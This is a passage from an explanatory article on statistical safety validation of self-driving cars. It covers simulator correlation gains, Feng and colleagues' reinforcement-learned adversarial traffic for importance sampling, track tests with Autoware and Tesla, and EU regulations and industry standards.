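Chaudhuri and Willcox give a formula for the best possible gain. If the tester can run the simulator without limit and its outcomes have correlation ρ with the real ones, the tester needs 1 − ρ² times as many real tests as without a simulator. For a failure rate, ρ is the correlation between failures in the two environments, which measures how consistently they sort the same conditions into failures and successes. The correlation between the margins can be much higher.

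In the simulator with random errors of standard deviation 1, the simulated and real margins have a correlation of 0.95. If the robot falls once in ten rollouts, simulated and real falls have a correlation of 0.76, and using the simulator can reduce the number of real runs needed by up to 58%. If it falls once in a million, the correlation drops to 0.41 and the maximum reduction to 17%, from 95 million real runs to 79 million.

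A small number of paired tests can also miss rare disagreements between the real robot and the simulated one. If both stay upright in all 60 pairs, the measured correction is zero, but by the 3/n rule they could still disagree in up to 5% of rollouts. A million extra simulations can't narrow that range, so the method works for measuring a success rate of 55% or 90% but not a failure rate of one in a million. For rare failures, the tester has to go back to importance sampling and choose the tests deliberately, which again requires knowing p(x).

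### A real car among simulated traffic

Some tests replace only part of the simulator with real equipment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) drove a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, on an empty track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. They kept the car's position matched with the simulation, so the real and simulated cars reacted to each other. They used a four-kilometre highway track in Michigan and the Mcity urban track.

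In ordinary simulated traffic, the real car would almost never meet a dangerous situation. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train the simulated cars to act as a proposal distribution. The simulated cars almost always drive normally, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move with a learned probability. An importance weight corrects for the difference between this probability and the one in ordinary traffic.

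The simulated traffic receives a reward of zero for a run without a crash, and minus the product of two importance weights for a run with one. One weight is for the traffic policy being trained, and the other is for a fixed policy that collects the training data. Averaged over the training runs, this product equals the average squared weight under the policy being trained, which determines the variance of the estimate. The traffic therefore learns to make the crash estimate precise, rather than simply to cause as many crashes as possible.

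Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because dangerous moments are so rare that uneventful driving obscures the training signal. When trained on the full data, the adversary learned nothing. Feng and colleagues deleted the moments when no crash was possible within about a second and joined the rest together, which removed 99.3% of time steps in one experiment.

In a simulated highway test with 400-metre runs, the trained traffic needed about 91,000 runs to reach the precision that normal simulated traffic reached in 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. At a simulated German roundabout, the number fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. Feng and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. These figures count only test runs, not the computation used to train the traffic. When the training data came from the traffic being trained, the traffic caused more and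 more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same average as estimates from the normal simulated traffic. That traffic comes from a model fitted to recorded driving, and the researchers assume that a crash rate measured in it represents safety on real roads. The method speeds up only the sampling, so any error in the traffic model carries over into the estimate. *TeraSim*, the later platform from the same research group, also depends on the simulated traffic being representative of real driving.

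Putting a real car in the loop corrects part of the response, because the brakes, steering, tyres and software delays are real. How other drivers react to the car and how often they make mistakes are still simulated. The later Mcity tests also left out detection errors. Track tests with a pedestrian dummy, such as those by Fremont and colleagues, include detection, but the dummy can be in only one place at a time and has to start at the right moment.

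Liu and colleagues describe their 2026 track tests as a feasibility demonstration, since they lacked the resources for thorough testing. Besides the car with Autoware, they tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving software. It passed both of the prepared scenarios they tried, one with another vehicle and one with a pedestrian or cyclist. Autoware's estimated crash rate came entirely from simulation, so no track result has yet corrected it.

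The researchers also used prepared scenarios to test the response without estimating a rate. For cars cutting in, they took 11,701 examples from recorded driving and calculated how hard the following car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They compared this with how hard human drivers brake in these situations, sorted the cases by difficulty, and tested the harder ones more densely. The resulting collision shares are useful to developers, but they are not failure rates because the researchers did not weight the cases by how often they occur. During the simulated traffic tests, Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

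### What regulators accept

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, let a manufacturer support its case with simulated tests if it shows that the simulation tools are credible, partly by validating them against physical tests. Comparing the same scenario in simulation and on a track gives evidence about how the vehicle responds. To claim a failure rate, the manufacturer also has to justify how often each scenario occurs, which takes driving records.

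Liu and colleagues argue that the main industry standards, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, are not enough for highly automated cars. They say these standards concentrate on the vehicle's components and safety features instead of how it drives among other people. They also criticise relying on fixed scenarios with a definite outcome, because a car that runs on neural networks can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. They propose that independent testers put the car through a set of prepared scenarios, much like a driving test, and also estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic. To estimate the crash rate, the testers would need a traffic model that the manufacturer had not tuned, and driving records to check that model against.
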